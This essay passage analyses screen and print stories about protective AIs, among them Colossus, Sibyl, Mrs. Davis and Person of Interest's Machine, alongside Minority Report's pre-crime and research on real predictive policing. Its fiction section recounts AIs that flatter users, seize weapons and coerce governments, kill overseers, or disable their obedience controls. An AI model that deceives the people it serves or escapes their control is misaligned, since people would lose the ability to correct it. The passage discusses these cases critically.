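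Sibyl eventually tells Akane the truth because it judges that she will see why society needs the system. She does, though she doesn't think it is just. She offers to take Makishima alive if Sibyl withdraws its order to execute Kogami, and Sibyl agrees because it needs her. Most characters in these stories get less from an AI than Akane does. But her colleague Shusei Kagari, who finds out the secret without being told, disappears after Sibyl's agent turns a gun on him.

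Mrs. Davis, the AI in Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's series of the same name, has a much sillier secret. People worldwide talk to it through an earpiece. It gives them advice and good deeds to do, and rewards the best users with virtual wings. To reach people who won't wear an earpiece, it has a willing user repeat its words aloud, much like the Director's messengers, except that the user keeps control of their body. Simone, a nun, is one of the few people who refuse to use it. It promises to shut itself down if she finds the Holy Grail.

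Late in the series Simone meets Joy, the programmer who wrote the original code, and learns that the AI began as a customer app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American restaurant chain, which turned it down. This origin explains both the wings and the quest, because the chain had described complete customer satisfaction as its holy grail and the AI took the phrase literally. The AI is still trying to please diners, though its users believe it has a wise plan for humanity.

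Mrs. Davis's trivial origin doesn't make its advice bad. But when the truth is unwelcome, it can't both satisfy its users and look after them, and it admits that it tells them what they want to hear. Nobody forces them to listen, so its control is gentler than Rehoboam's. It is also harder to notice, because people who always hear what they hoped to hear have no reason to ask who is choosing the words. In the end Simone asks Mrs. Davis to shut down and it keeps its promise, although millions of people who love it would have said no.

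### Colossus, which tells everyone

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* shows that much of the trouble with a protective AI would remain without secrecy. Charles Forbin builds a computer to control America's nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. The president announces this on television. Colossus discovers its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The merged machine then tells the world that it brings peace and that people may choose between a peace of plenty and a peace of "unburied death".

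People know that Colossus rules them, what it wants and what will happen if they disobey. They can hate it and conspire against it. Some try to disable the missiles, but Colossus sees through the plot and explodes two warheads in their silos. Openness lets people object, but it doesn't make Colossus listen, and Forbin had made sure that nobody could switch it off. Still, Forbin knows that Colossus watches him day and night and controls his life, whereas Caleb didn't know that Rehoboam was steering his and blamed himself for how it went.

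### What a hidden guardian needs to stay good

Of the AIs discussed so far, the Machine comes closest to a hidden guardian that stays good. ARIIA was right about Balochistan, Rehoboam knows Caleb well, and Samaritan's forecasts are excellent, so correct predictions can't be the reason.

*Person of Interest* makes the Machine look better by giving it tasks that end. Reese saves someone, the episode finishes, and the person goes home to a life that the Machine has no plans for. Serac and Pierce want lasting order, so no rescue could complete their work, and anyone who might upset that order becomes another case. The Machine looks worst when the series gives it a long-term aim, stopping Samaritan, and it sends the team to Congressman McCourt.

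Any secret system that watches millions of people will sooner or later meet an honest employee who wants to talk, and a story about a good system has to decide who silences him. ARIIA kills Ethan, and Sibyl gets rid of Kagari. Nathan Ingram's death also protects the Machine's secret, but government agents kill him, so the audience blames them. The exception is a worker at Thornhill Utilities who disappeared after looking inside one of the Machine's boxes, a detail the series passes over quickly.

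It also needs an AI that accepts refusal. The Machine lets Finch spare McCourt, and Mrs. Davis switches itself off when asked. Both AIs do this because the writers made them that way, and nobody in either story could have forced them to. ARIIA's operators presumably also expected it to keep accepting refusal, but it eventually stopped.

In *Murderbot* (2025), an Apple TV+ series based on Martha Wells's books, a security android has secretly disabled the device that forces it to obey orders. A team of scientists hires it as a guard without knowing this, and it keeps protecting them, mostly to avoid being found out and scrapped. It is only partly a hidden guardian, because the scientists know it is watching them but don't know it is free to stop protecting them, or to kill them.

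When they find out, some of them are terrified, and they argue about it in front of the android. They end up trusting it, and later get it released from the company that owns it. They can come to trust it because there are only a handful of them, they have seen what it does when they are in danger, and they can question it themselves. The Machine could have had that conversation with Fusco years before anyone told him, but not with everyone in New York.

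## Pre-crime on screen: Minority Report and the problem of prevented evidence

Unlike the scientists in *Murderbot*, who could judge their guard by what it did, the police in *Minority Report* can't easily check their predictors. When they prevent a predicted murder, they lose the evidence that would have shown the prediction was right.

The Precrime unit comes from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, published in January 1956. Steven Spielberg's 2002 film keeps the unit but changes most of the plot. In both, the predictors are three human "precogs", not an AI. TeachPrivacy points out that AI predictions assume past patterns will continue, whereas precogs supposedly see the future itself. Precrime also differs from a hidden guardian because everybody knows about it. The two works are still relevant here because they show that even when predictions are rarely wrong, it remains unclear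 what anyone may do to a person who hasn't yet done anything.

### Three seers and a vote

In Dick's story, the precogs Donna, Jerry and Mike sit clamped into chairs in New York, babbling. Machines turn the babble into punched cards bearing the names of criminals and victims, at most a week or two before the crime. The police then send the would-be criminals to a detention camp. Precrime covers every kind of crime and has cut felonies by 99.8%, according to its founder and commissioner, John Anderton.

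The precogs rarely agree completely. When two of them agree, the machines accept their prediction as the majority report and set aside the third precog's minority report. A radio announcer compares this to checking one computer against two others. If each precog were right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would be right 97.2% of the time. But this reasoning fails if the precogs are answering different questions, as they are in Anderton's case.

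The film takes place in Washington in 2054, where Precrime is a six-year-old pilot programme about to go national. Its precogs, Agatha and the twins Arthur and Dashiell, foresee only murders, which they see as images. Judges watch the images by video link and approve the arrest without hearing from the accused, whom the police then keep in a coma indefinitely. Anderton runs the police team, and Lamar Burgess directs Precrime. When one precog sees a different future from the other two, Precrime destroys the record of that vision so that the precogs will seem infallible.

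### Why the evidence disappears

The puzzle about prevented crimes takes only a few steps.

1. The precogs report that a man will kill his wife on Friday.
2. The police arrest him on Thursday, and on Friday she is alive.
3. Taken literally, the report was false. To justify the arrest, the police have to say that he would have killed her if they had left him alone.
4. They didn't leave him alone, so nobody will ever see what he would have done.

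Early in the film, Anderton arrests Howard Marks for "the future murder of Sarah Marks and Donald Dubin" (quoted in Movie Mistakes, *Minority Report*). Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, suggests "counterfactual murder" as a better name for such a charge, because no murder ever takes place. Dick's Anderton recognizes this difficulty, calling the commission of the crime "absolute metaphysics" and admitting that his prisoners are, in a sense, innocent.

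The film's Anderton is more confident. He rolls a ball along a surface, and Danny Witwer, a government agent who is auditing Precrime, catches it before it falls. Anderton says that catching it doesn't change the fact that it was going to fall. He is right about the ball, but people know it would have fallen because they have seen so many others hit the floor. Precrime rarely sees what happens when it doesn't intervene, and the people it arrests, unlike the ball, could have changed their minds.

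The drop in crime is better evidence, though more about Precrime as a whole than about any one prisoner. Suppose a city had 100 murders a year and has none once the arrests begin. If the police arrest 100 people a year, most of them were probably going to kill somebody, unless fear of Precrime explains the drop. If they arrest 1,000, the murder figures would be the same, but as many as 900 of those arrested may have been harmless.

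Dick's story mentions one direct test of the predictions. Five years earlier, a man got away from the police and committed the murder predicted on his card, at the time and place the precogs had foreseen. Anderton remembers this as a failure, but it is also one of the few times anyone has seen a prediction of murder come true.

### What happens when the suspect finds out

In the story, a card names Anderton as the future killer of Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. He goes on the run and finds the minority report, which is Jerry's. Jerry's vision accounted for Anderton reading the card, and in that future Anderton decides not to kill anyone.

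Anderton's wife, Lisa, who also works for Precrime, thinks of the thousands of people in the camp. "Perhaps all of them would have reacted that way," she says, and adds that Precrime could have told them the truth. Anderton replies that this would have been too risky. "With precogs around?" she asks. Her argument is better than he realises, because Precrime could warn a man and then look at the next card. If the precogs still saw a murder, the police could stop him; otherwise, he could stay at home.

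Kaplan goes much further. He wants the Army to regain the power it lost to the police, and he tells a rally that knowledge of the future always cancels itself out, so none of the prisoners would have committed a crime. But Anderton changed his mind because he read his card, and the prisoners never saw theirs, so the cards couldn't have changed their minds. Kaplan has a good argument for trying warnings, but he hasn't shown that the prisoners were harmless.

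Anderton then discovers that all three reports about him describe different futures.

| Precog | What Anderton knows in that future | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Donna | That Kaplan is plotting against Precrime | Kills Kaplan |
| Jerry | That the precogs have predicted the murder | Spares Kaplan to save his own job and freedom |
| Mike | That Kaplan will use Jerry's report to destroy Precrime | Kills Kaplan after all |

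Donna and Mike both predict that Anderton will kill Kaplan, but for different reasons and in different circumstances, so they form a majority only if those differences are ignored. Mike is right only because no later report gives Anderton a reason to change his mind again. Anderton shoots Kaplan at the rally and goes into exile on another planet. Not long before, he had told Lisa that Precrime didn't deserve to survive if it had to imprison innocent people. He has now killed a man to save it, and the people in the camp stay there. He assures his successor that the same thing can happen only to a commissioner because nobody else sees the cards, which is true only because Precrime doesn't show them to anyone else.

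In the film, the precogs see Anderton shoot a stranger, Leo Crow, and he tracks Crow down to find out why. In Crow's hotel room he finds photographs suggesting that Crow abducted his missing son. He nearly fires, then decides to arrest Crow instead. But somebody has hired Crow to plant the photographs, and Crow's family will get the money only if he dies. Crow kills himself with Anderton's gun, in much the way the precogs foresaw. Their images were close to what a camera would have recorded, but they made the death look like Anderton's choice rather than Crow's, and judges watching them would have convicted Anderton.

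At the end, the precogs predict that Burgess will kill Anderton. Burgess, who knows about the prediction, kills himself instead. The authorities close Precrime and pardon everyone it has imprisoned.

Knowing the prediction stops two men from committing murder in the film, but in the story it first stops Anderton and then gives him a new reason to kill. Neither result shows what a prisoner who didn't know the prediction would have done. Howard Marks is already attacking with a pair of scissors when the police reach him, and he is later pardoned with the other prisoners. The pardon is still reasonable, because Precrime destroyed the dissenting visions that might have helped sort the dangerous prisoners from the harmless ones.

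### The murder that looked like an echo

Burgess hired Crow because Anderton had started asking about an old case. Agatha's mother, Anne Lively, had given her up and later tried to get her back, but Precrime depended on Agatha. Burgess paid a man to kill Lively, knowing that his own officers would stop him. After they took the man away, Burgess killed her himself in the same manner. The precogs sometimes see a murder more than once, and the technicians had learned to ignore the repeats, which they called echoes. When the precogs saw Burgess's murder of Lively, the technicians took the vision for an echo of the first and deleted it.

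Precrime's files therefore record Lively as somebody it saved. An auditor who checked only its statistics would count her case as a prevented murder. Anderton learns more because he compares records from two places. He hears from the prison warden that Lively disappeared soon after her rescue, and finds that Agatha's vision of the crime is missing from Precrime's files.

The technicians had a sensible reason for ignoring echoes, but they could easily have kept the images. Because they deleted them, anyone who knew the rule could commit a murder that would pass for an old one, and only insiders knew the rule. The destruction of minority reports is harder to excuse. Keeping the precogs' location secret might protect them, but destroying a dissenting vision protects only Precrime's reputation. It also harms the accused, because a defence lawyer would first ask whether all three precogs agreed.

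In Dick's story, a duplicate of every Precrime card goes to Army headquarters, a safeguard the film lacks. This prevents Anderton from hiding his own card for more than a day. But the Army wants to replace the police, and Kaplan uses its access to the reports to attack Precrime. An independent court would have been a better place to send the duplicates. Even after a prediction nearly puts him in the camp, Anderton regrets that the police announced it publicly, because he says they could otherwise have cautiously withdrawn it.

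### Whether Precrime's prisoners deserve punishment

Philosophers have argued about pre-punishment, or punishing people for crimes they haven't yet committed, since Christopher New defended it in 1992. In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman adapts New's example. A sheriff knows that a driver will speed tomorrow and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards, so the sheriff jails him overnight. In the morning the driver goes free and speeds. Kaiserman finds nothing wrong with this in principle, though the right conditions would hardly ever arise.

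This defence doesn't cover Precrime. The driver does speed, so the sheriff has an offence to punish. If the sheriff had kept the driver in jail to prevent the speeding, Kaiserman says, it wouldn't have been punishment, because there would have been no crime to punish. Such detention might still be justified as prevention, but it should last only as long as the danger. Precrime's indefinite comas look much more like a sentence for murder.

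Greene replies that real courts already do something similar. In one of his examples, John's friends tell the police that he is plotting to murder his ex-wife. Detectives follow him and arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun. A court can convict him of attempted murder, although he hasn't touched her. Greene thinks that in some such cases the law is really punishing people for what they would have done, and in others for intending a killing and taking a step towards it.

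The comparison with attempt law makes Precrime seem less alien, but Precrime lacks that law's safeguards. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their own laws, prosecutors must prove both intention and a "substantial step", such as lying in wait. Someone who freely gives up the plan has a defence. When Anderton's card appears in the story, he has never heard of Kaplan and so has no plan to give up.

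The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that pre-punishment ignores people's ability to change their minds while they still have a "window of moral opportunity". Christopher New answered that waiting is an empty gesture if we know that someone won't change. Precrime can't use that answer because it hasn't tried telling people what it has predicted, so it doesn't know whether they would change their minds.

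Pre-punishment may also create some of the criminals it catches. In Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* (2021), a company lets its staff take their own pay from a vault on Fridays, and every Monday it fires anyone it predicts would steal. An employee who still has a job on Friday knows she can steal safely, since any firing would have happened already. So the company fires people who would have stayed honest if they had feared getting caught afterwards. Dick's Precrime has likewise replaced ordinary jails and fines. Greene argues that arrests in such a society should soar. Some of the people in Anderton's camp may be there because nothing else deterred them.

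### Prison, killing or interruption

In *Person of Interest*, the government kills people on the Machine's relevant list, while Reese watches those on the irrelevant list and steps in. Lisa suggests a gentler response, a warning.

| Response | Can the person still decide against the crime? | Cost if the prediction is wrong | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprisonment by Precrime | No | Years in a camp or a coma | Mostly the prediction itself |
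| Killing on the relevant list | No | A life | Whatever the dead person leaves behind |
| Watching and interrupting | Often, until Reese steps in | Loss of privacy, perhaps an injury | What Reese sees the person do |
| Warning | Yes | A fright | What the person does next |

Killing people because of a prediction is worse than imprisoning them, as Precrime does, even if the predictions are equally good, because a killing can't be undone. The film's prisoners go home once Burgess's crimes come out, but the people Shaw shot in Person of Interest would still be dead if the predictions about them turned out to be wrong.

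Interruption has a practical advantage because it can produce evidence. Reese waits and watches, so he may see someone buy a gun or follow a victim home. By the time he intervenes, the person may have committed an ordinary crime, such as attempted murder, which the police can prove without mentioning the Machine. The longer he waits, the better the evidence becomes and the more chance the person has to back out. But the danger to the victim also grows, and nobody has given Reese permission to take that risk.

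The objection to pre-punishment doesn't apply to interrupting a crime. When Reese knocks a gun out of someone's hand, he isn't claiming that the person deserves to suffer for a murder that never happened. Someone who abandons the plan early enough can go home.

Person of Interest is still open to the wider objection to pre-crime. Lucia Zedner, a law professor at Oxford, argues in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* that coercive prevention needs strict limits. Her example is a British terrorism law from 2006, under which buying a map or a railway timetable can lead to life imprisonment if the buyer intends to prepare an attack. Philosophers have argued that nobody should inflict serious harm through punishment without a very well-supported moral argument. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*,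 applies the same demand to locking people up for safety alone. Reese usually does less harm than that, but he starts searching homes and tapping phones when his only evidence is a number.

Stopping a determined killer once may not be enough, because he can try again, and someone would have to keep watching him to be sure of preventing the murder. Kaiserman considers round-the-clock surveillance grossly disproportionate for a man who likes to speed. It might be proportionate for a would-be murderer, but he could then spend years under surveillance for a murder he never committed.

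Interruption therefore only softens this part of the objection, and in one respect Reese treats people worse than Precrime does. Howard Marks at least hears what the police think he was about to do. Reese may stop a man by telling him he knows about his plan, but he can't say how he knows. If the Machine is wrong, the man has no way to find the mistake.

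## What real predictive policing does, and what trials of it found

In 2012 and 2013, researchers tested crime forecasts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. A computer program and a human analyst each marked the places where they expected crime, and on test days the police never saw the forecasts that the researchers were checking. Withholding forecasts is tolerable for car theft, but the police in *Minority Report* could have tested their precogs this way only by not acting on some predictions of murder, which nobody would accept.

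Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will be involved in it (person-based). The systems that researchers have evaluated use far less information than the Machine does. They rely mostly on records the police already hold, and none of the three in this table monitors phone calls.

| System | Input | Model | Output | Police response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
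| PredPol's method, Los Angeles | Type, place and time of the past year's reported crimes | Each crime raises the risk in its area for a while | 20 boxes on a map, each 150 metres square | Officers patrol the boxes when they have time |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | Past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder, season | A regression that estimates each block's risk | Blocks with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month | Officers on overtime patrol the blocks |
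| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Arrests alongside people who were later murdered | A count of those links, with recent ones weighing more | 426 names | District commanders decide |

### Crimes as aftershocks

PredPol was for years the best-known place-based system in the United States. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method, which resembles the models that seismologists use for earthquakes. The expected number of crimes per day in a box at time t is

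λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, and the sum adds extra risk for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a box has one burglary every 100 days, so that μ is 0.01, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary the rate is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.03, three times the usual rate. A week later the extra risk has halved and the rate is 0.02. The program calculates the rate for every box, without using any data about who lives there, and prints the 20 with the highest rates for each shift.

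In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the program's unused boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Random boxes would have contained 1.0%. In Maidstone, one of the two Kent districts, the program's boxes contained 9.8% and the analyst's 6.8%. Across the three areas, the program predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. It still missed more than nine crimes in ten, though its boxes covered only 0.11% of Maidstone at any one time.

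The program seems to have outperformed the analyst partly because its predictions changed little from day to day. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day, compared with 27% of those drawn by the analyst, who tended to move them to where the latest crimes had occurred. Much of what the program predicted was therefore that high-crime blocks would continue to have high crime.

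### Whether the patrols prevented anything

In the second part of the trial, officers in three Los Angeles divisions got either the program's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the program's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%.

That figure comes from comparing days when officers spent a lot of time in the boxes with days when they spent little, not from comparing the program's days with the analyst's. On the program's days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. But nobody assigned the minutes at random. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, and they have less of it on days with many burglaries, so some of the association may come from crime reducing patrol time.

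The analyst's maps showed about half as large an effect, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects is smaller than its own standard error, so chance alone could easily have produced it, and the results don't show that the program's maps worked better than the analyst's. The Foothill division used each kind of map on 62 days and had almost the same number of crimes with both, 346 on the program's days and 347 on the analyst's.

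The trial is therefore good evidence that the program forecasts crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that acting on its forecasts prevents more crime. Five of the seven authors disclosed that they had founded or were advising PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces involved. The work was more careful than most, and these ties are no reason to dismiss it, but they made an independent trial more valuable.

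Shreveport had run a trial in 2012, and RAND, an American research institute, published its evaluation in 2014. Three police districts received maps of blocks at risk of property crime, while three similar districts received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations, so the trial should have isolated the value of the forecasts. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

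The reasons are hard to separate. Six districts are too few to reveal a modest effect, and the commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics. The commander of two of the districts gave the patrols their own supervisor and freed them from routine calls. These officers stopped people for minor violations and asked about property crimes nearby. During the first four months, property crime there fell 35% compared with the control districts. The other commander's officers looked for truants and drug dealers between ordinary calls, and crime in that district didn't change significantly. Both commands later put in less effort, and the early gain shrank.

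This leaves open whether the maps or the police work produced the benefit. A commander who puts that much effort into a neighbourhood might get the same result from a map of last month's burglaries. The blocks that the model marked red and orange also changed so little that the department decided to run the model monthly instead of weekly.

### Eighty guesses a day in Plainfield

The lowest published success rate for PredPol comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 against police reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary. By 2023 the company had renamed itself Geolitica.

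Plainfield suited the test because its police had bought the software but hardly used it. Where police acted on the predictions, the company could say that a predicted burglary didn't happen because a patrol had scared the burglar away. Precrime's predictions are hard to check for the same reason. The Markup removed the 129 predictions whose locations an officer had happened to visit, and this made no real difference to the results.

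The success rate was low partly because the software made far more predictions than there were crimes. It made 80 predictions a day, while the city had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months, or a little more than one a day. Even a perfect forecaster who had to name 80 boxes a day would have been right about 1.4% of the time, if each crime matched one box. A real version of the Machine would face the same base-rate problem.

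A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) puts this at 34 out of 336, or 10%, and describes the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That comparison seems too harsh, because the boxes in force at any moment covered at most 8% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles, and a match also required the right type of crime. Boxes placed at random would probably have predicted 2% or 3% of the crimes. But a patrol officer who knows the town would also do better than chance. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought their own experience led them to much the same predictions.

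Crime reports are also incomplete. Fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2022, so some of the Plainfield predictions counted as wrong may have been right, but nobody can tell which ones.

Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

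### How patrols can create their own evidence

Police usually record a burglary because the victim calls them, whereas they usually record a drug sale because an officer was there to see it. If the next day's patrols depend on records of what officers saw, officers return to places where police have already recorded crime and record more there.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) considers two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. A patrol in either has a one in ten chance of finding some. Because the police have spent more time in North, their records show eight crimes there and two in South. They now divide 100 patrols in proportion to those records, sending 80 to North and 20 to South.

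| | North | South |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crimes on record at the start | 8 | 2 |
| Patrols | 80 | 20 |
| Crimes the patrols find | 8 | 2 |
| Crimes on record afterwards | 16 | 4 |

North still has 80% of the recorded crime, so the next 100 patrols will split the same way. Everyone involved has behaved sensibly, and the new data seem to confirm the old. In reality, chance would shift the figures somewhat, but Ensign and colleagues show that the records settle on a split that depends on the starting records and luck, never on the true, even one.

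The outcome is more extreme if the districts have different crime rates. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South. South should get slightly more than half of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them, because each extra crime found there brings more patrols, which find more crimes.

This can take years, though. If both districts start with ten crimes on record, the average path of this model takes roughly 290,000 patrols before South gets two thirds of them, or about eight years at 100 patrols a day. The imbalance grows faster when the districts differ more, and a department that sends every patrol to the top-ranked district reaches it on the first day. The paper also reports a simulation of two real areas of Oakland, California, based on estimates of drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation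 moved towards giving it 100%.

Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose such reports make up half the weight of the data and reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%. By the paper's formula, South then ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, when its proper share is 52.4%. The remaining error is small in this example but grows with the difference between the districts. The calculation also assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police, which they often aren't.

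The paper's remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and to discard more where patrols are common. In the table, North gets 80% of the patrols, so the police would keep only 20% of its eight new crimes for the model, or 1.6 on average. They would keep 80% of South's two, which is also 1.6. The model then gets equal counts for the two districts, which have equal crime. The discarded records are true, but North had more records than South only because the police patrolled it more.

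### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016) published the best-known demonstration of the loop a little earlier, in *To predict and serve?*. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crimes from 2010. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a simulated population of the city with a national health survey.

The two maps were very different. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, since surveys show that people of different races use drugs at similar rates. The police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, and the algorithm would have sent officers back to those largely Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the researchers simulated the extra crimes that the added patrols would find, the predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

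PredPol answered that it didn't predict drug crimes, precisely because police can enforce drug laws selectively. "Our practice is to use the most objective data available," its representative told Mic. This answer is good but incomplete. Oakland's police weren't using the software in this simulation, and a model of burglaries would be much less exposed to the feedback loop. But the version Plainfield bought also forecast gun crime, and officers presumably discover some illegal guns by stopping and searching people.

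The company's founders later ran their own study in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the places. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts in that respect, but it can't show that the analysts were fair. The Markup's investigation of 38 American cities and counties found that the software tended to pick neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents.

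The Machine in *Person of Interest* avoids this feedback loop because it watches the whole country all the time and doesn't need patrols to report crimes. Its designers gave up everyone's privacy to achieve this, and a real police force that wanted to avoid the loop by collecting data evenly from everybody would have to do the same.

### Chicago's list of victims and suspects

Chicago's Strategic Subject List is the closest real counterpart to the irrelevant list. Like the Machine, it identified people without indicating whether they were likely to be victims or perpetrators. The police began using the first version in March 2013. It was based on a finding that people who have been arrested alongside someone who is later murdered run a much higher risk of being murdered themselves.

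Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for RAND. The model counted two kinds of link. If the police had arrested Andre with Ben, and someone later killed Ben, Andre had a first-degree link. If they had arrested Andre with Carl, and Carl with Ben, Andre had a second-degree link. Each additional link raised the score by more than the last, and a few people's scores rose so high that the designers capped them at 500 times the normal risk. Police headquarters then adjusted the list by hand and sent 426 names to the districts.

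The police department didn't tell its districts what to do with the names on the list. In most of the management meetings that the researchers attended, nobody mentioned it. Some commanders sent officers to people's homes, and others told officers to talk to anyone on the list they came across. People on the list had more contact with the police than a matched group who were not on it, but they were no less likely to be shot or killed.

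People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure rests on only nine arrests, so the true one could be much smaller or larger. The police suggested that detectives had looked through the list for suspects after shootings. If so, they were using a model built to identify potential murder victims to find suspects. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the list had provoked more shootings, but couldn't rule it out.

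The case of Robert McDaniel, who was 22 and had no record of violence, illustrates the change of purpose. He learned that he was on the list when a police officer turned up unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The first model had estimated people's chances of being killed, so an officer relying on it would have warned him that he was in danger.

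One of the 22 districts tried something like that. Its commander or a deputy went with someone from a non-profit group to tell people, or their families, that they were at high risk of being killed, and to offer help. This is close to the warning that Lisa Anderton suggests in Dick's story. The researchers could not find out who accepted the help, and the district contained less than 5% of the people on the list.

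Even an excellent response would have saved few lives, because only three of Chicago's 405 murder victims in the following year were among the 426 people on the list.

The forecast had some value, since about 0.7% of the people on the list were murdered within the year, 233 times the rate for residents without a criminal record. But an officer who expected a murder for every name would nearly always be wrong. The developers said that a later version did much better, with 29% of its top 400 people involved in gun violence over 18 months. That figure again combines people who were shot with people who did the shooting. Chicago retired the list in 2019.

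### Offering jobs to people who may be shot

Sara Heller and three co-authors returned to the part of Chicago's idea that had been lost. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), they trained a model on police records of almost 644,000 people to predict only who would be shot. This avoids part of the feedback problem, because arrests depend on where officers go and whom they suspect, while gunshot wounds are usually recorded no matter who is shot.

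Of the 500 people whom the model put at highest risk, 13% were shot in the next 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The forecast is remarkable by the standards of this field, but it would be a terrible basis for arresting anyone, since it predicts who will be a victim and 87% of the 500 were not shot. Heller and her co-authors suggest using it to offer social services.

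The READI Chicago programme tested that kind of response. It offered men at very high risk an 18-month job together with cognitive behavioural therapy, which here teaches people to notice and interrupt the thoughts that lead to violence. An algorithm identified some of the men, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others, and the rest came from jails and prisons. Monica Bhatt, Heller and their co-authors randomly assigned 2,456 men either to an offer of a place or to a control group, and reported the results in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024).

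The men selected were in danger. Over 20 months, there were 11 incidents in which a man was shot or killed for every 100 men in the control group. The main outcome, an index of three kinds of serious violence, showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but after a correction for testing several outcomes, the drop could have been due to chance.

The men whom outreach workers had referred did far better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times they were victims fell by 43%. The researchers had decided to analyze this group separately before they saw the results, which makes the finding more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it still needs to be replicated. One possible reason these men did better is that outreach workers could tell who was ready to accept a job, which police records don't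 show.

The strongest argument for READI is that someone it wrongly predicts will be shot gets an offer of work and therapy, whereas the Chicago police sent officers to the homes of people they were wrong about. Men can decline READI's offer, and 45% of those who received one never started.

Place-based forecasts can also lead to help. In Newark, New Jersey, a method that compares crimes with land use showed that many aggravated assaults were happening in vacant lots. According to The Markup, a housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Like a hidden guardian, a better-lit lot protects people who have never heard of the forecast, but they can see the lights and ask the city why they are there.

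### What the law allows

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

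The word "solely" narrows the ban. A score based only on someone's age, address and character would be illegal, but software that helps detectives examine a suspect's purchases of explosives would not. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban. So do forecasts of who will become a victim, though the Act classes these as high-risk. Chicago's first model, which estimated a person's chance of being murdered, might therefore have been legal. Problems began when detectives used it for other purposes, and a European police force that did the same would have to explain why the list had not become a banned prediction of offending.

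It is unclear whether this law would allow the Machine. The Machine relies on what people say and buy, which is better evidence than their personality, but it gives Finch no facts that a human could assess. Its "relevant" list might be exempt, because the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security.

Britain has been moving towards more prediction. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, which used police and government data to look for characteristics that raise a person's risk of committing murder. The ministry had renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", which is accurate enough but tells the public much less. It said the study was only research and used data only about people with at least one conviction. Statewatch thought the documents showed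 that the study also covered victims and people who had sought police help, which the ministry denied.

In August 2025 the British government also announced plans for an interactive map of England and Wales that would use AI to forecast where crime was likely. It aimed to have the map working by 2030, and named knife crime and antisocial behaviour among the targets. Antisocial behaviour is a broad category, and much of it is recorded only if somebody chooses to complain or an officer chooses to take notice, so the map's designers will have to deal with the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe.

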